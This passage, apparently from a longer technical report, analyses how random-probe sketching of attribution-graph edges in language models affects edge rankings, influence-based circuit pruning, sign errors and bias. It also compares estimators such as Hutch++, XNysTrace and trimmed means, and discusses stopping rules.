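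A dominant direction in the Jacobian makes the individual estimates noisier but can keep the ranking stable. If nearly all influence on a target block passes through one output direction, a probe multiplies the strengths of all edges from one source point by nearly the same random number. Even a single probe can then rank these edges correctly, although each estimate may be off by 141 percent. Edges into another block are multiplied by a different random number, so a ranking across blocks can still change, and many edges of one block can enter or leave the circuit together.

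Hall and Miller treat independent errors as the hardest case for a ranking, which seems to conflict with the second example. Two errors can be perfectly negatively correlated, but the average correlation among n errors with equal variance can't be lower than −1/(n − 1). In a long list, negative correlation can therefore do only limited harm on average, though it can still affect particular pairs.

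Shared randomness can greatly reduce computation in other problems. *Ultra Fast Medoid Identification via Correlated Sequential Halving* (Baharav and Tse, 2019) describes a method for finding the data point with the smallest average distance to all others by comparing every candidate with the same random reference points. On a dataset of about 100,000 cells, the method needed 2.1 distance computations per cell, while an adaptive method with independent samples needed 420. Some of this gain comes from the different search procedure. On a smaller version of the dataset, correlation between pairs accounts for a factor of 6.6, according to their theory.

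Edges may gain less than the points Baharav and Tse studied. They found that the points hardest to tell apart also had the most correlated errors, which makes sense because two central points are at similar distances from all the other points. But two edges of equal strength can be active at completely different positions, and then c is small.

According to *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), the only way to find out whether shared random numbers help is to repeat the simulation without them. A sketch doesn't need the second run if the researcher stores each probe's estimate for both edges. The researcher can then estimate the error of the comparison from the variance of the differences, and what it would have been with independent probes from the two separate variances.

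### Signed edges

Sharing has a worse effect in the random sum of targets. With one probe, the estimates for edges out of the same source differ only in the target's random sign, so they all have the same absolute value and cannot rank those edges by absolute weight.

More probes solve this, but the share of the top K edges that gets replaced now depends on K, because the relative error grows further down the ranking. For a source with 7,500 edges whose weights fall as 1/k, where k is the edge's rank, keeping the top 10 at a Jaccard index of 0.8 takes about 3,000 backward passes. Keeping the top 20 at the same index takes more than the 7,500 passes needed to compute the exact graph.

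*Make the most of what you have* (2025) shows the same problem in a different application. It estimates how central each node of a yeast network is, and these values span many orders of magnitude. After 300 matrix-vector products, even the best method had a relative error of 30 percent on its worst entry, although the error over the whole list was much smaller.

### Guarantees for the top K

If edges at the cutoff are nearly tied, no reasonable number of probes guarantees the exact top K. Kolpaczki and colleagues also use a more lenient criterion, the inclusion-exclusion error. It is the smallest ε for which every selected item is at most ε below the weakest member of the true top K and every omitted item is at most ε above it.

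The earlier bound for a million edge strengths gives such a guarantee. With about 420 probes, all estimates are within 50 percent of the true strengths with 95 percent probability. Every selected edge then has at least a third of the strength of the true K-th edge, and the list includes every edge more than three times as strong as the K-th. With 10,500 probes, the minimum strength rises from a third to 0.82 of the K-th edge's strength, and the threshold for certain inclusion falls from three to 1.22 times that strength. Both guarantees also hold when edges share probes.

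Such guarantees give every edge the same number of probes, although an edge far from the cutoff needs few. If one edge is 50 percent from the cutoff and another is 10 percent, the first needs only a twenty-fifth as many. Adaptive methods use this. They treat the problem as a multi-armed bandit, in which each candidate is an arm and each noisy measurement is a pull. *Information maximization for a broad variety of multi-armed bandit games* (2025) describes a standard rule, LUCB:

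1. Sort the candidates by their current estimates and split them into a provisional top K and the rest.
2. Find the member of the top K with the lowest lower confidence bound, and the candidate outside it with the highest upper bound.
3. Stop if the upper bound exceeds the lower one by less than ε. Otherwise, measure both candidates again and return to step 1.

*Collaborative Top Distribution Identifications with Limited Interaction* (2020) states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, LUCB finds an acceptable top K using on the order of H ln(H/δ) measurements. H is roughly the sum of 1/gap² over all candidates, where a candidate's gap is its distance from the cutoff, or ε if that is larger. Equal sampling can require far more measurements. *On Finding the Largest Mean Among Many* (2013) constructs problems with n candidates in which an adaptive method needs on the order of n measurements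 and every non-adaptive method needs at least about n^1.98.

Adaptive sampling still needs many measurements to separate near ties. *The Simulator* (Simchowitz, Jamieson and Recht, 2017) proves that finding the single best candidate takes at least on the order of the sum of 1/gap² measurements, even if the method knows the full list of true values but not which candidate has which. Knowing b in advance would therefore not remove the need to separate close edges.

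These methods assume that each candidate can be measured separately, which is the main obstacle to using them on attribution graphs. A backward pass measures all edges into a target block together, so leaving out one edge doesn't reduce the number of passes. Skipping a block's remaining passes is possible only when none of its edges are near the cutoff. With K = 1,000, b = 1 and 26 probes, almost 1,200 edges are within two standard deviations of the cutoff. If these edges were spread evenly over 100 target blocks, each block would have about 12 of them, and every block would need more probes. If they were all in 20 blocks, the other 80 could stop early.

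Baharav and Tse's halving procedure fits this setting better than LUCB. It measures all remaining candidates with the same random points, drops the worse half and repeats. A version for edges could drop target blocks instead of single edges. However, their proof covers only the search for one best candidate and would have to be extended to a top K.

Adaptive sampling does not help rank signed edges into a single feature. *Top-m identification for linear bandits* (2021) covers candidates whose values are each the dot product of a known vector and a shared unknown vector. Signed edges have this form, with the scaled decoder vector as the known part and J^T e_t as the unknown part, but one backward pass computes J^T e_t exactly.

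The choice of targets for exact passes can be adaptive, and in *circuit-tracer* it already is. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes how the program recalculates each node's influence at intervals during the run and uses it to choose the 7,500 features to include.

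## How does edge error change a pruned circuit?

Edge error can change a pruned circuit much more than it changes a list of the strongest edges. The usual pruning method adds nodes and edges until they account for a fixed percentage of the total influence, so many tiny errors can together add many false edges to the circuit. An error on one edge also changes the influence of nodes further upstream.

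### Influence-based pruning

Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes first and then the edges:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight.
2. Divide each weight by the total weight of all edges into the same target, so that every node's incoming edges sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A, where A_ji is the share of node j's input that comes from node i.
3. Add up the influence along all paths. A covers paths of one edge, A² covers paths of two, and the full sum is B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^-1 − I.
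4. Weight each output token by its probability and calculate every node's total influence on the outputs.
5. Sort the nodes by influence, keep them from the top until they hold 80 percent of the total, and delete the rest.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 4 on the remaining graph. Score each edge by its share A_ji times the influence of its target j, and keep the top edges until they hold 98 percent of the total score. An output token's own influence counts as its probability.

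A node's influence is the probability that a random walk visits it, where the walk starts at an output token and steps backwards, choosing each source with a probability equal to its share. An attribution graph has no cycles, so the walk always ends and the sum in step 3 is finite. Katz centrality, an older network measure that *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) describes, also adds up paths of all lengths, but it discounts longer ones. Influence-based pruning doesn't, so a token at the start of a long path can have as much influence as the last feature before the output.

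Ameisen and colleagues found on 20 prompts that this measure predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

They say they chose their thresholds of about 80 and 98 percent by hand and call them arbitrary. These settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. The PyPI release of the *circuit-tracer* package by Hanna and colleagues has the same defaults, 0.8 and 0.98, but the code example in the accompanying paper sets the edge threshold to 0.95. Mazur and colleagues use 0.8 and 0.98 but apply them separately to image and text nodes, because a joint cutoff could delete whole regions of one stream.

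Implemented literally, the published pseudocode gives every node an influence of zero. It defines A_ji as the weight from i to j but then computes Bp, where p is the vector of output weights, and output tokens influence nothing. The intended product is p^T B. The pseudocode also drops the node that crosses the 80 percent mark, whereas Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* defines the threshold as the smallest set of nodes that reaches it. This one-node difference hardly matters among hundreds of nodes. The example below follows Neuronpedia's definition.

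### A six-node example

Suppose a graph has two input tokens X and Y, two early features P and Q, a later feature R, and one output token O, which has probability 1. Only the eight edges in the table are possible. The noisy weights have a typical error of 0.7.

| Edge | Exact weight | Exact share | Noisy weight | Noisy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R→O | +9 | 0.9 | +8 | 0.8 |
| Q→O | −1 | 0.1 | −2 | 0.2 |
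| P→R | +3.6 | 0.9 | +3.2 | 0.8 |
| Q→R | +0.4 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| X→P | +1 | 1 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| Y→P | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| X→Q | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Y→Q | +1 | 1 | +0.9 | 0.9 |

With exact weights, the backward walk goes from O to R with probability 0.9 and on to P with probability 0.9, so P has an influence of 0.81. It reaches Q directly with probability 0.1 or through R with probability 0.09, which gives 0.19. The other influences follow in the same way:

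| Node | Exact influence | Noisy influence |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| P | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| X | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Q | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Y | 0.19 | 0.71 |

In the exact graph, R, P and X account for 87 percent of the total, so pruning deletes Q and Y and leaves a single chain, X→P→R→O.

In the noisy graph, R, Y and P hold only 77 percent of the total. Adding Q brings this to 90 percent, so pruning keeps Q and deletes X. It also keeps all six edges between the remaining nodes, because removing the weakest would leave only 94 percent of the score. Of the seven edges that appear in either circuit, two appear in both, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.29.

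A researcher would also draw different conclusions from the two circuits. In the exact circuit, token X produces the output, but the noisy circuit leaves X out and shows token Y both promoting the output through P and suppressing it through Q. Yet the two strongest edges, R→O and P→R, have errors of only about 11 percent.

### How one error spreads

Let N = (I − A)^-1, and let E be the matrix of errors in the shares. To first order,

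(I − A − E)^-1 ≈ N + N E N

The left N carries the error from the edge's target forward to the output, and the right N carries it back from the edge's source to every node that feeds into that source.

Normalization adds a complication, because an error in one weight changes the shares of all edges into the same target. Suppose that the absolute weight of the edge from k to j is too large by δ. For any node v other than j, the influence then changes by about

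r_j · (δ/S_j) · (N_kv − N_jv)

Here r_j is the influence of node j, or its probability if it is an output token, and S_j is the total absolute weight of its incoming edges. N_kv is the influence of v on k, or 1 if v and k are the same node. Nodes that feed mainly into k gain influence, while those that feed into j's other sources lose it.

Nodes with a large influence on the output but weak inputs therefore amplify errors most. P is such a node, with an influence of 0.81 and a total input of only 1. The error of 0.6 on Y→P moves 0.49 of influence from X to Y. The same error on an edge into O, which has a total input of 10, could move at most about 0.06.

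One backward pass from P would compute the weights of P's incoming edges exactly. With the other noisy weights unchanged, this puts X back in the circuit and removes Y. But Q stays, and its only remaining input is X→Q, a false edge with a weight of −0.1. When step 6 normalizes the weights again, this edge gets a share of 1 and enters the circuit, even though ranking by weight would have put it last.

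Errors also accumulate along a path. If noise assigns a tenth of the input share to the wrong sources at every node, a five-step walk has at least a 0.9^5, or 59 percent, chance of following its original route, so no node's influence can change by more than 0.41. This limit holds even when the errors are too large for the first-order formula.

### Absolute values turn noise into weight

Taking the absolute value of an unbiased edge estimate biases it upward. If the true weight is zero and the error is normal with standard deviation s, the absolute estimate averages s√(2/π), or about 0.8s. The bias falls to 0.17s when the true weight is s and to 0.02s when it is 2s. Almost all of the bias therefore comes from edges with weights at or near zero, and an attribution graph can have many of these.

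Suppose a target has one true edge of weight 1 and 2,000 zero edges with noise of 0.01. The zero edges receive a total absolute weight of about 2,000 · 0.008 = 16, so the true edge's share falls from 1 to 1/17, or about 0.06. If this happens at two nodes in a row, the true path keeps only 0.35 percent of the influence.

The true edge still has by far the largest weight, and top-K selection would rank it first. But a cumulative threshold keeps adding edges until it reaches its percentage. In this example, reaching 80 percent takes about 980 false edges, where one edge would have been enough without noise. If a circuit shrinks markedly when the number of probes increases, that is a sign of this problem.

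Adding probes can solve this problem, but it takes much more compute. Raising the true edge's share to one half takes 255 times as many probes, and raising it to 0.9 takes about 20,600 times as many. If the noise of 0.01 came from 100 probes, even reaching one half would take more than three times as many passes as computing an exact graph with 7,500 targets.

The usual consistency check does not reveal the bias either. Mazur and colleagues measure how far the sum of the signed weights into a feature is from its preactivation. In the example, independent errors would change this signed sum by only about 0.45, because most of them cancel, while the sum of the absolute weights rises by 16.

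Edge strengths from the Hutchinson estimator don't have this bias. They are never negative, so they need no absolute value, and the estimate for a zero edge is exactly zero. The bias affects only signed edges, whether the sketch uses a random sum of targets or random projections.

Edge error can also change conclusions about a graph's overall shape. Palit and colleagues calculated 35 structural statistics per graph and used them to predict how accurate a linear probe is at each layer, with a rank correlation of 0.91. In their toxicity graphs, layers with accurate probes had more concentrated influence and a higher density of edges. False edges make influence less concentrated but increase density, so they would make a layer look worse for probing on the first statistic and better on the second. If some layers have more active features than others, noise could create differences between layers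 that don't exist in the model.

### Removing the false weight

The first step is to set impossible edges to zero. A feature can influence only later layers, at the same or a later token position. If features are spread evenly over layers and positions, this rules out about three quarters of all ordered pairs. Zeroing these edges also prevents noise from creating cycles, which would let the backward walk visit a node more than once.

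A researcher can delete small estimates before normalizing. The cutoff should depend on each edge's noise, which can be measured from the spread of its estimates across probes. Mazur and colleagues already drop exact edges below 0.001, but that fixed cutoff would remove little of the noise in the example.

Another option is to split the probes, using one half to select the edges and the other half to estimate their weights. The next table shows these methods applied to the target with 2,000 zero edges, with the total number of probes held fixed. The shares are calculated from the expected false weight.

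| Method | Expected false weight | True edge's share |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16 | 0.06 |
| Drop estimates below 3 standard deviations | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Drop estimates below 4 standard deviations | 0.005 | 0.99 |
| Split the probes and select at 3 standard deviations | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Split as above and drop edges whose halves disagree in sign | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Splitting the probes doubles the variance of each half, so three standard deviations in a half correspond to a weight of 0.042, close to the 0.04 of the simple cutoff at four. The simple cutoff is therefore better at removing false edges in this example, but splitting gives accurate weights to edges near the cutoff. An edge with a true weight of 0.03 passes a cutoff of 0.04 only if its error is at least 0.01, so the edges that pass have an average estimate of 0.045. Estimating them again with a second set of probes would bring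 the average back to about 0.03.

Any cutoff also deletes real but weak edges. If a target has 100 true edges of 0.02 each, their total weight is twice that of the one strong edge, but a cutoff of 0.04 removes about 98 of them. Thresholding works well only when a few edges carry most of the influence.

When a graph combines token positions, summing signed estimates before taking absolute values lets much of the noise cancel. For 1,024 zero edges with independent noise of 0.01, the false weight is about 0.26 when summing first and 8.2 when taking absolute values first. Mazur and colleagues sum first when they prune, although real edges with opposite signs can then cancel as well. Before this step, they use absolute weights at single positions to choose which features to trace further, so noise could still affect that choice.

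### Keeping only edges that recur

Repeated sketches can expose false edges because different probes produce different ones. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) does something similar with pruning thresholds, pruning one exact graph under several settings and keeping only the edges that appear every time. With nine settings, the average Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh deliberately chose dissimilar settings, such as a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold, so researchers who prefer similar settings would probably get more similar circuits.

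For sketches, this rule can work much better than averaging. Suppose a researcher runs five independent sketches of the target with 2,000 zero edges, each with noise of 0.01. Averaging the five reduces the noise to 0.0045, but an 80 percent threshold still keeps about 940 false edges, hardly fewer than the 980 from one sketch. Requiring an edge to appear in all five circuits leaves about 56 false edges, but a true edge with a 90 percent chance of appearing in each circuit then has only a 59 percent chance of being kept.

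Parekh's experiments do not test this use, since every circuit came from the same exact weights. Parekh notes that the method adds nothing if the circuits are nested, because their shared edges are then the smallest circuit, but circuits from independent sketches are unlikely to be nested.

### Wrong signs

Influence-based pruning ignores signs, so a sign error changes only how a researcher reads the circuit. In the six-node example, Q weakly supports R, but the noisy graph shows it suppressing R. A researcher would conclude that Q opposes the output along both of its paths, although the path through R supports it.

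When an edge is estimated from random sums of targets, the probability that its estimate has the wrong sign is about Φ(−√(mp/(1 − p))), where p is the edge's share of its source's squared weight.

| Share of the source's squared weight | Chance of a wrong sign with 100 probes | Probes for a 1 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.04 percent | 49 |
| 1 percent | 16 percent | 540 |
| 0.1 percent | 38 percent | 5,400 |

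Getting an edge's sign right takes far fewer probes than estimating its weight to within 10 percent. But the sign of a path's effect is the product of its edges' signs, so a single wrong sign reverses it. If each edge on a four-edge path has an independent 10 percent chance of a wrong sign, the path's effect has about a 30 percent chance of having the wrong sign.

Dropping small estimates removes most sign errors along with the false weight. An edge with a true weight of half a standard deviation gets the wrong sign 31 percent of the time. A cutoff at three standard deviations keeps only 0.6 percent of such edges, and fewer than 4 percent of those have the wrong sign.

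The safest way to check a path before publishing it in an explanation is to run an exact backward pass from each target along it. Steering experiments can also find sign errors. Ameisen and colleagues note that, when attention is frozen, these experiments will almost always confirm a direct edge because they measure the same linear effect as the edge weight. They are therefore a weak test of an exact edge, but they would expose a sketched edge with the wrong sign.

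### Broken paths

Losing one edge can disconnect everything upstream of it. Suppose that sketching removes 11 percent of a circuit's edges, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.8 with the exact circuit. If each edge is equally and independently likely to be lost, a path of five edges survives 56 percent of the time. Strong paths are more likely to survive because their edges are further from the cutoff. Mechanisms with parallel routes are also more likely to survive. If a mechanism has two such five-edge paths that share no edges, at least one survives 80 percent of the time.

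Many methods then delete whatever the missing edge has cut off. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) prunes the edges between each pair of layers separately and discards all nodes no longer connected to the target. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing a model's knowledge, removes nodes with no remaining outgoing edges. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* removes neurons that have lost all their inputs or all their outputs. This cleanup makes the graph easier to read but hides the gap, because one bad estimate near the output can remove a correctly estimated chain of features.

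Noise can do the same damage while the graph is being built. Mazur and colleagues first trace the features that seem most influential. When they reach their limit of 1,000 backward passes, they merge the remaining features into error nodes, which have no inputs. If a noisy estimate ranked an important feature too low to be traced, the graph would omit everything that influences the output only through that feature, and later pruning could not restore it.

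Most features near the limit seem to matter little. When Mazur and colleagues raised the number of passes from 500 to 1,500, the pruned graphs doubled in size, but their rank correlation with ablation results rose only from 0.66 to 0.69. An error early in the search is a greater risk, because a feature close to the output can still determine which parts of the model the search explores.

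## Which estimators need fewer probes?

Some estimators compute the few dominant directions exactly and sketch only the rest. They work best on the steep spectra that make plain probes noisy. They can reduce the number of passes a hundredfold for edge strengths, but the reduction is usually smaller for signed edges, because much of their noise comes from other strong edges.

### Hutch++

*Hutch++* applies deflation to the trace. An edge strength is the trace of B = J J^T, and with k vectors per stage the procedure is:

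1. Draw k random vectors and multiply each by B. This takes a backward pass for J^T and a forward product for J.
2. Compute an orthonormal basis Q of the k results. It lies close to the dominant directions, because multiplying by B stretches those most.
3. Run a backward pass from each column of Q and add up the squared entries. The sum is the exact strength inside the subspace.
4. Draw k new probes, subtract the part of each that lies in the subspace, and apply the Hutchinson estimator to what is left.
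5. Add the results of steps 3 and 4.

Only step 4 introduces error. Suppose Q contained exactly the k largest eigenvectors. The next eigenvalue can't exceed the average of those k, which is at most tr(B)/k. The squares of all remaining eigenvalues therefore sum to at most tr(B)²/k, and k probes leave a relative error of at most √(2/k) · 1/√k = √2/k. Doubling k halves this error, whereas doubling the number of plain probes divides their error by only 1.4. A relative error of ε thus takes on the order of 1/ε products instead of 1/ε². Random vectors find the eigenvectors only approximately, which changes only the constant. No method that uses only products with B can improve on this order for every positive semidefinite matrix.

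Ethan Epperly's thesis, *Make the most of what you have*, gives an explicit bound for Hutch++ of about 8.5/ε products for an error of ε. A third of these products need a forward product as well as a backward pass, so estimating an edge strength takes about 11.3/ε passes. That is 113 passes for a 10 percent error, compared with 200 plain Gaussian probes in the worst case, and 1,130 for a 1 percent error, compared with 20,000. Hutch++ has the better worst-case guarantee only for errors below 18 percent.

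On steep spectra, the procedure does much better than this guarantee. For example, singular values of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on over 4,096 directions have a participation ratio of 2.5. The ten largest directions carry 94 percent of the edge strength. The other 6 percent has a participation ratio of 31, so it is small and easy to sketch. With k = 10, the exact top ten directions would give a standard deviation of 0.46 percent. For the approximate directions found with random vectors, the thesis bounds it at 1.6 percent. The procedure takes 40 passes. With 40 plain Gaussian probes, the error would be 14 percent, and reaching 1.6 percent would take about 3,100 probes.

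On a flat spectrum, Hutch++ uses two thirds of its matrix-vector products to find and measure directions that are no more important than the rest. For the identity matrix with Gaussian probes, its error is about √3 times that of plain probes with the same number of products.

### Leave-one-out estimators

Hutch++ uses each random vector either to find directions or to sketch the remainder. A leave-one-out estimator uses it for both:

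1. Multiply k random vectors by the matrix.
2. Leave out one vector and build the subspace from the other k − 1.
3. Estimate the remainder with the vector left out, which is independent of that subspace.
4. Repeat for each vector and average the k estimates.

*Make the most of what you have* derives a formula that gets all k subspaces from a single matrix factorization, without k times the work or further passes through the model. For a general matrix and a budget of s products, the resulting XTrace estimator removes s/2 directions, compared with s/3 for Hutch++. A variant for positive semidefinite matrices, XNysTrace, removes s. If each eigenvalue is 0.9 times the previous one and s is 60, the errors shrink roughly like 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12 for Hutch++, 0.9^30 ≈ 0.04 for XTrace and 0.9^60 ≈ 0.002 for XNysTrace, apart from factors that grow slowly with s.

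J J^T is positive semidefinite, so XNysTrace can estimate edge strengths. Each product with J J^T takes a forward and a backward computation, which reduces XNysTrace's advantage. For the same number of passes, XNysTrace removes twice as many directions as Hutch++.

### Row norms instead of diagonals

Researchers often want the strength of each source's edge into a block, as well as the total. If J has one column per source, these strengths are the squared column norms of J. The backward product used so far, z^T J, has one entry per source, and the square of each entry estimates that source's strength. The strengths are also the diagonal entries of J^T J, so one could instead multiply J^T J by a random vector and then multiply the result by the same vector, entry by entry.

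The direct method is usually much better. Its relative variance is at most 2/m for every source, regardless of the other sources. The diagonal estimator's error for one source depends on how much its column overlaps with every other column:

relative variance = (1/m) Σ_{i≠j} (x_j · x_i)² / ‖x_j‖⁴

where x_j is the column of source j. Suppose there are 1,000 sources of equal strength and every pair of columns has a cosine of 0.1. The relative variance is then about 10/m. For a source with one hundredth of the others' strength, it is about 1,000/m, or 500 times the direct method's maximum. Each probe also takes two passes instead of one. The diagonal estimator is better only if the columns barely overlap, and with random signs it is exact if they are perpendicular.

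Tests in *Make the most of what you have* show the same difference. On a regression matrix with 100,000 rows, direct estimates of the row norms followed the true values closely, while the diagonal estimates carried almost no information and were often negative. For the yeast network from the section on rankings, rewriting the diagonal as the row norms of the matrix's square root cut the worst relative error almost tenfold with 20 products. J already serves as that square root, so edge strengths get this benefit without any rewriting.

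The direct method can also use deflation. Forward products from k random source vectors find the main output directions, k backward passes measure each source's strength along them exactly, and k further probes estimate the rest. If 90 percent of a source's strength lies in the subspace those directions span, 99 passes give an error of at most 2.5 percent, compared with 14 percent for 99 plain probes. For a source entirely outside the subspace, the limit rises to 25 percent, because only a third of the passes help. Weak sources are the most likely to lie entirely outside it. The thesis's leave-one-out version, XRowNorm, improved on this method only slightly in tests.

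For signed edges from random projections, deflation means computing the dominant directions' contribution to e^T J d exactly and projecting only the remainder.

Removing too few directions can increase the error of a diagonal estimate. Han, Li and Zhu (2024) tested such estimates on matrices with 1,000 rows in *Stochastic Diagonal Estimation with Adaptive Parameter Selection*. When 50 eigenvalues were equally large and the rest were tiny, removing 20 or 40 directions gave larger errors than removing none, while removing 60 gave smaller errors.

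### Sketching the effect of deleting tokens

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) combines exact computation with sketching for a related problem. The task is to find how deleting each token of a prompt would change a number φ, such as the log-probability of a fixed answer. Testing n tokens directly takes n runs of the model.

One method gives every token a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and multiplies that token's term in every attention average by 1 − w_i, so raising the weight from 0 to 1 gradually deletes the token. It then expands φ as a Taylor series in these weights. One backward pass gives all first-order terms. The second-order term for deleting token i alone is T_ii, a diagonal entry of a matrix too large to compute, and higher orders have similar diagonal terms.

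Their guarantee requires φ to be stable, which means that for every B > 0 and every order r ≥ 1,

‖T^(r)‖_F ≤ α(B)/B^r

where T^(r) is the array of order-r coefficients and α is a function that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. The proof uses B = 4, so the limit on the coefficients shrinks fourfold with each order, and log_4(1/ε) orders are enough for an error proportional to ε. The algorithm has five steps:

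1. Draw a random vector g and compute how the gradient of φ changes along g, up to the required order. At second order, this gives Σ_j T_ij g_j for every token i.
2. Multiply by g_i to estimate T_ii, and treat the higher orders in the same way. The vectors are complex Gaussians, because real ones don't give the right averages at higher orders.
3. Use the same sketches to estimate how noisy each token's result is.
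4. Delete each of the K noisiest tokens in turn and run the model exactly.
5. Use the sketched values for all other tokens.

A token's noise depends only on its own row of coefficients, and stability limits the sum of all squared rows, so at most about 1/ε tokens can have a variance above ε. Step 4 handles these tokens, and about 1/ε sketches reduce the standard deviation of the others to ε. For a fixed probability of failure, the bound is on the order of min(n, √(ln(1/ε))/ε) model calls, so beyond a certain length, longer prompts don't require more calls. An earlier method sketched φ itself rather than its gradient, which made each token's noise depend on the coefficients of all tokens. Adapted to this problem, that method needs on the order of ln(n)/ε² calls.

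Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. They take φ(w) = w^T A w, where A is a random symmetric matrix of size d. The deletion effects are then the diagonal entries of A, and each call gives at most two products with A. After d/8 products, at least half of the diagonal entries still contain independent randomness that no method can predict. The largest error in estimating these entries is on the order of √(ln d)/d, and reducing it to ε takes on the order of √(ln(1/ε))/ε calls. The bound applies to any method that learns about φ only through such calls.

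The constants in the upper bound are large. With the settings used in the proof, an error of α(4)/16 with 95 percent probability takes about 14,500 sketches and 360 exact runs. Deleting each token in turn would take fewer calls for any prompt shorter than about 14,800 tokens.

The experiment used far fewer sketches. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct twelve short passages and a question whose answer was in the seventh, and they deleted whole passages instead of tokens. The seventh passage ranked as the most influential by gradient, so they evaluated it exactly and sketched the other eleven. They ran 128 trials with eight sketches each and up to four Taylor orders. The estimated size of the coefficients fell with each order, as stability requires, and the new sketches varied less than those from the earlier method with the same budget. The predicted noise stayed above the measured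 noise and followed it closely.

This is weak evidence for general stability because it covers only one prompt and four orders, and the most influential passage stayed in place. The paper calls the experiment a proof of concept and notes that twelve direct runs might be faster.

### What carries over to edges

The Taylor part of the method isn't needed for attribution-graph edges, because the frozen model is linear and has no higher-order terms to estimate.

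Activation patching is a closer match. Each edge could have a weight that moves its activation from the clean to the corrupted value. EAP is the first-order term of the Taylor series in these weights, and the second-order terms might recover some important edges that EAP misses where the gradient is near zero. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, more than twice the 14,800 calls in the calculation above, but each sketch takes several times as much compute as an ordinary run, so sketching may save little or no compute. It is also unclear whether edge weights are stable in the required sense. Liaw and colleagues warn that even for tokens, some ways of fading them out are not stable.

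The more useful idea for attribution graphs is to compute the worst items exactly and sketch the rest. This helps more with targets in a random sum than with tokens, because an exact run for one token removes only that token's error, while taking a strong target out of the sum also removes its noise from all other edges.

To find the strong targets, a researcher can send random signs forward from all sources at once. The squared signal at each target is an unbiased estimate of the target's total squared incoming weight, which is another row norm. Averaging the estimates from ten such forward products gives an error of at most 45 percent, enough to pick out targets many times stronger than the rest.

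### Grouping the targets

A less drastic option is to split the targets into groups and give each group its own probes. An edge then gets noise only from targets in its own group. *Make the most of what you have* calls this approach probing and traces it to particle physics.

Splitting the targets into random groups doesn't help, because with ten equal groups, each edge has about a tenth of the noise variance per probe but each group gets only a tenth of the probes. Grouping helps only if it separates strong targets from weak ones. Suppose a source has one edge of weight 10 and 20 edges of weight 1. With 101 probes that mix all the targets, the noise on a weak edge has a standard deviation of √(119/101) = 1.09, and the edge's sign is wrong about 18 percent of the time. With one exact pass for the strong target and 100 probes for the weak ones, the standard deviation is √(19/100) = 0.44, and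 the sign is wrong about 1 percent of the time.

For edge strengths, a good group contains rows of J that barely overlap, because all of the error comes from overlaps within a group. The Local Interaction Basis can be seen as a case of this, with one group per feature. The failed attempt to mix features amounts to merging these groups.

### Trimmed means

The higher Taylor orders require multiplying several Gaussian numbers, which occasionally gives a very large result that can distort the average. Liaw and colleagues therefore use a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest few of the m estimates before averaging the rest. For any distribution of estimates with finite standard deviation s, the error is at most 7s√(ln(16/δ)/m) with probability 1 − δ, if m is at least 64 ln(16/δ).

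For a single edge at δ = 5 percent, the trimmed mean's bound is 16.8s/√m, which is worse than the 4.5s/√m that Chebyshev's inequality gives for a plain average. For a million edges, where δ per edge is 5 · 10⁻⁸, the trimmed mean's bound is 31s/√m and Chebyshev's is about 4,500s/√m. Trimming is therefore useful when many estimates have heavy tails, for example when a probe is a product of several independent sign vectors.

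Ordinary edge strengths don't need trimming, because the plain average already has bounds that grow only logarithmically in 1/δ. Trimming would also bias them, because the estimates are skewed and the largest value removed is much further from the mean than the smallest. When an edge's squared norm is spread over many positions, dropping the largest and smallest of eight probe values gives on average only 75 percent of the true strength. With 100 probes, the loss is about 6 percent. An edge concentrated at one position loses nothing, so trimming could change which of the two edges ranks higher.

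Trimming across texts is even riskier. If an edge is active in only a few texts, the large values from those texts are the real signal, and a trimmed mean would discard them.

### Stopping rules

A researcher can add probes until the estimated error of the average estimate falls below a tolerance. If the estimates from m independent probes have standard deviation s, this error is about s/√m. A few skewed estimates can agree by chance, so the researcher should run about ten probes before applying this rule. For edge strengths, the researcher can also calculate a sufficient number of probes in advance from the √(2/m) limit.

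The k estimates inside a leave-one-out estimator give a similar rule, although they are slightly correlated because they share vectors. In the tests in *Make the most of what you have*, the predicted error was mostly within a factor of 1.5 of the true error. In one case, where the removed directions ended exactly at a sharp drop in the spectrum, it was only about 0.3 of the true error. Running one more batch after the rule is first met would guard against this. Adding about ten products at a time wastes less than doubling the total, which can collect almost twice as many as needed.

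*Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* uses a stopping rule for the number of directions too. Removing r directions takes 2r products, and sketching the rest to within an absolute error ε takes about

(4 ln(2/δ)/ε²) · ‖remainder‖_F²

more. The algorithm adds directions one at a time and stops when the total begins to rise. In an example with 1,000 eigenvalues equal to 1/i², which is the spectrum of J J^T when the singular values are 1/i, the best number was 7 for a 5 percent error with 99 percent probability. If those seven directions were perfect, three more products would be enough, for a total of 17. By the same formula, plain probes would need about 3,400, more than the 1,000 products that give the exact trace. On a flat spectrum, the rule stops early and leaves nearly all products for plain probes.

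### Choosing an estimator

| Edge type | Best estimator | Exact computation is better when |
|---|---|---|
| EAP score | None needed | Always, since one backward pass covers all edges |
| Signed edges on one prompt | Exact passes for strong targets, random sum for the rest | More than a source's few dominant edges matter |
| Strength between two blocks, steep spectrum | Hutch++ or XNysTrace | The target block has fewer rows than the sketch has passes |
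| Strength between two blocks, flat spectrum | Plain random signs | As above |
| Strength of each source's edge into a block | Squared backward products, with deflation if the spectrum is steep | As above |
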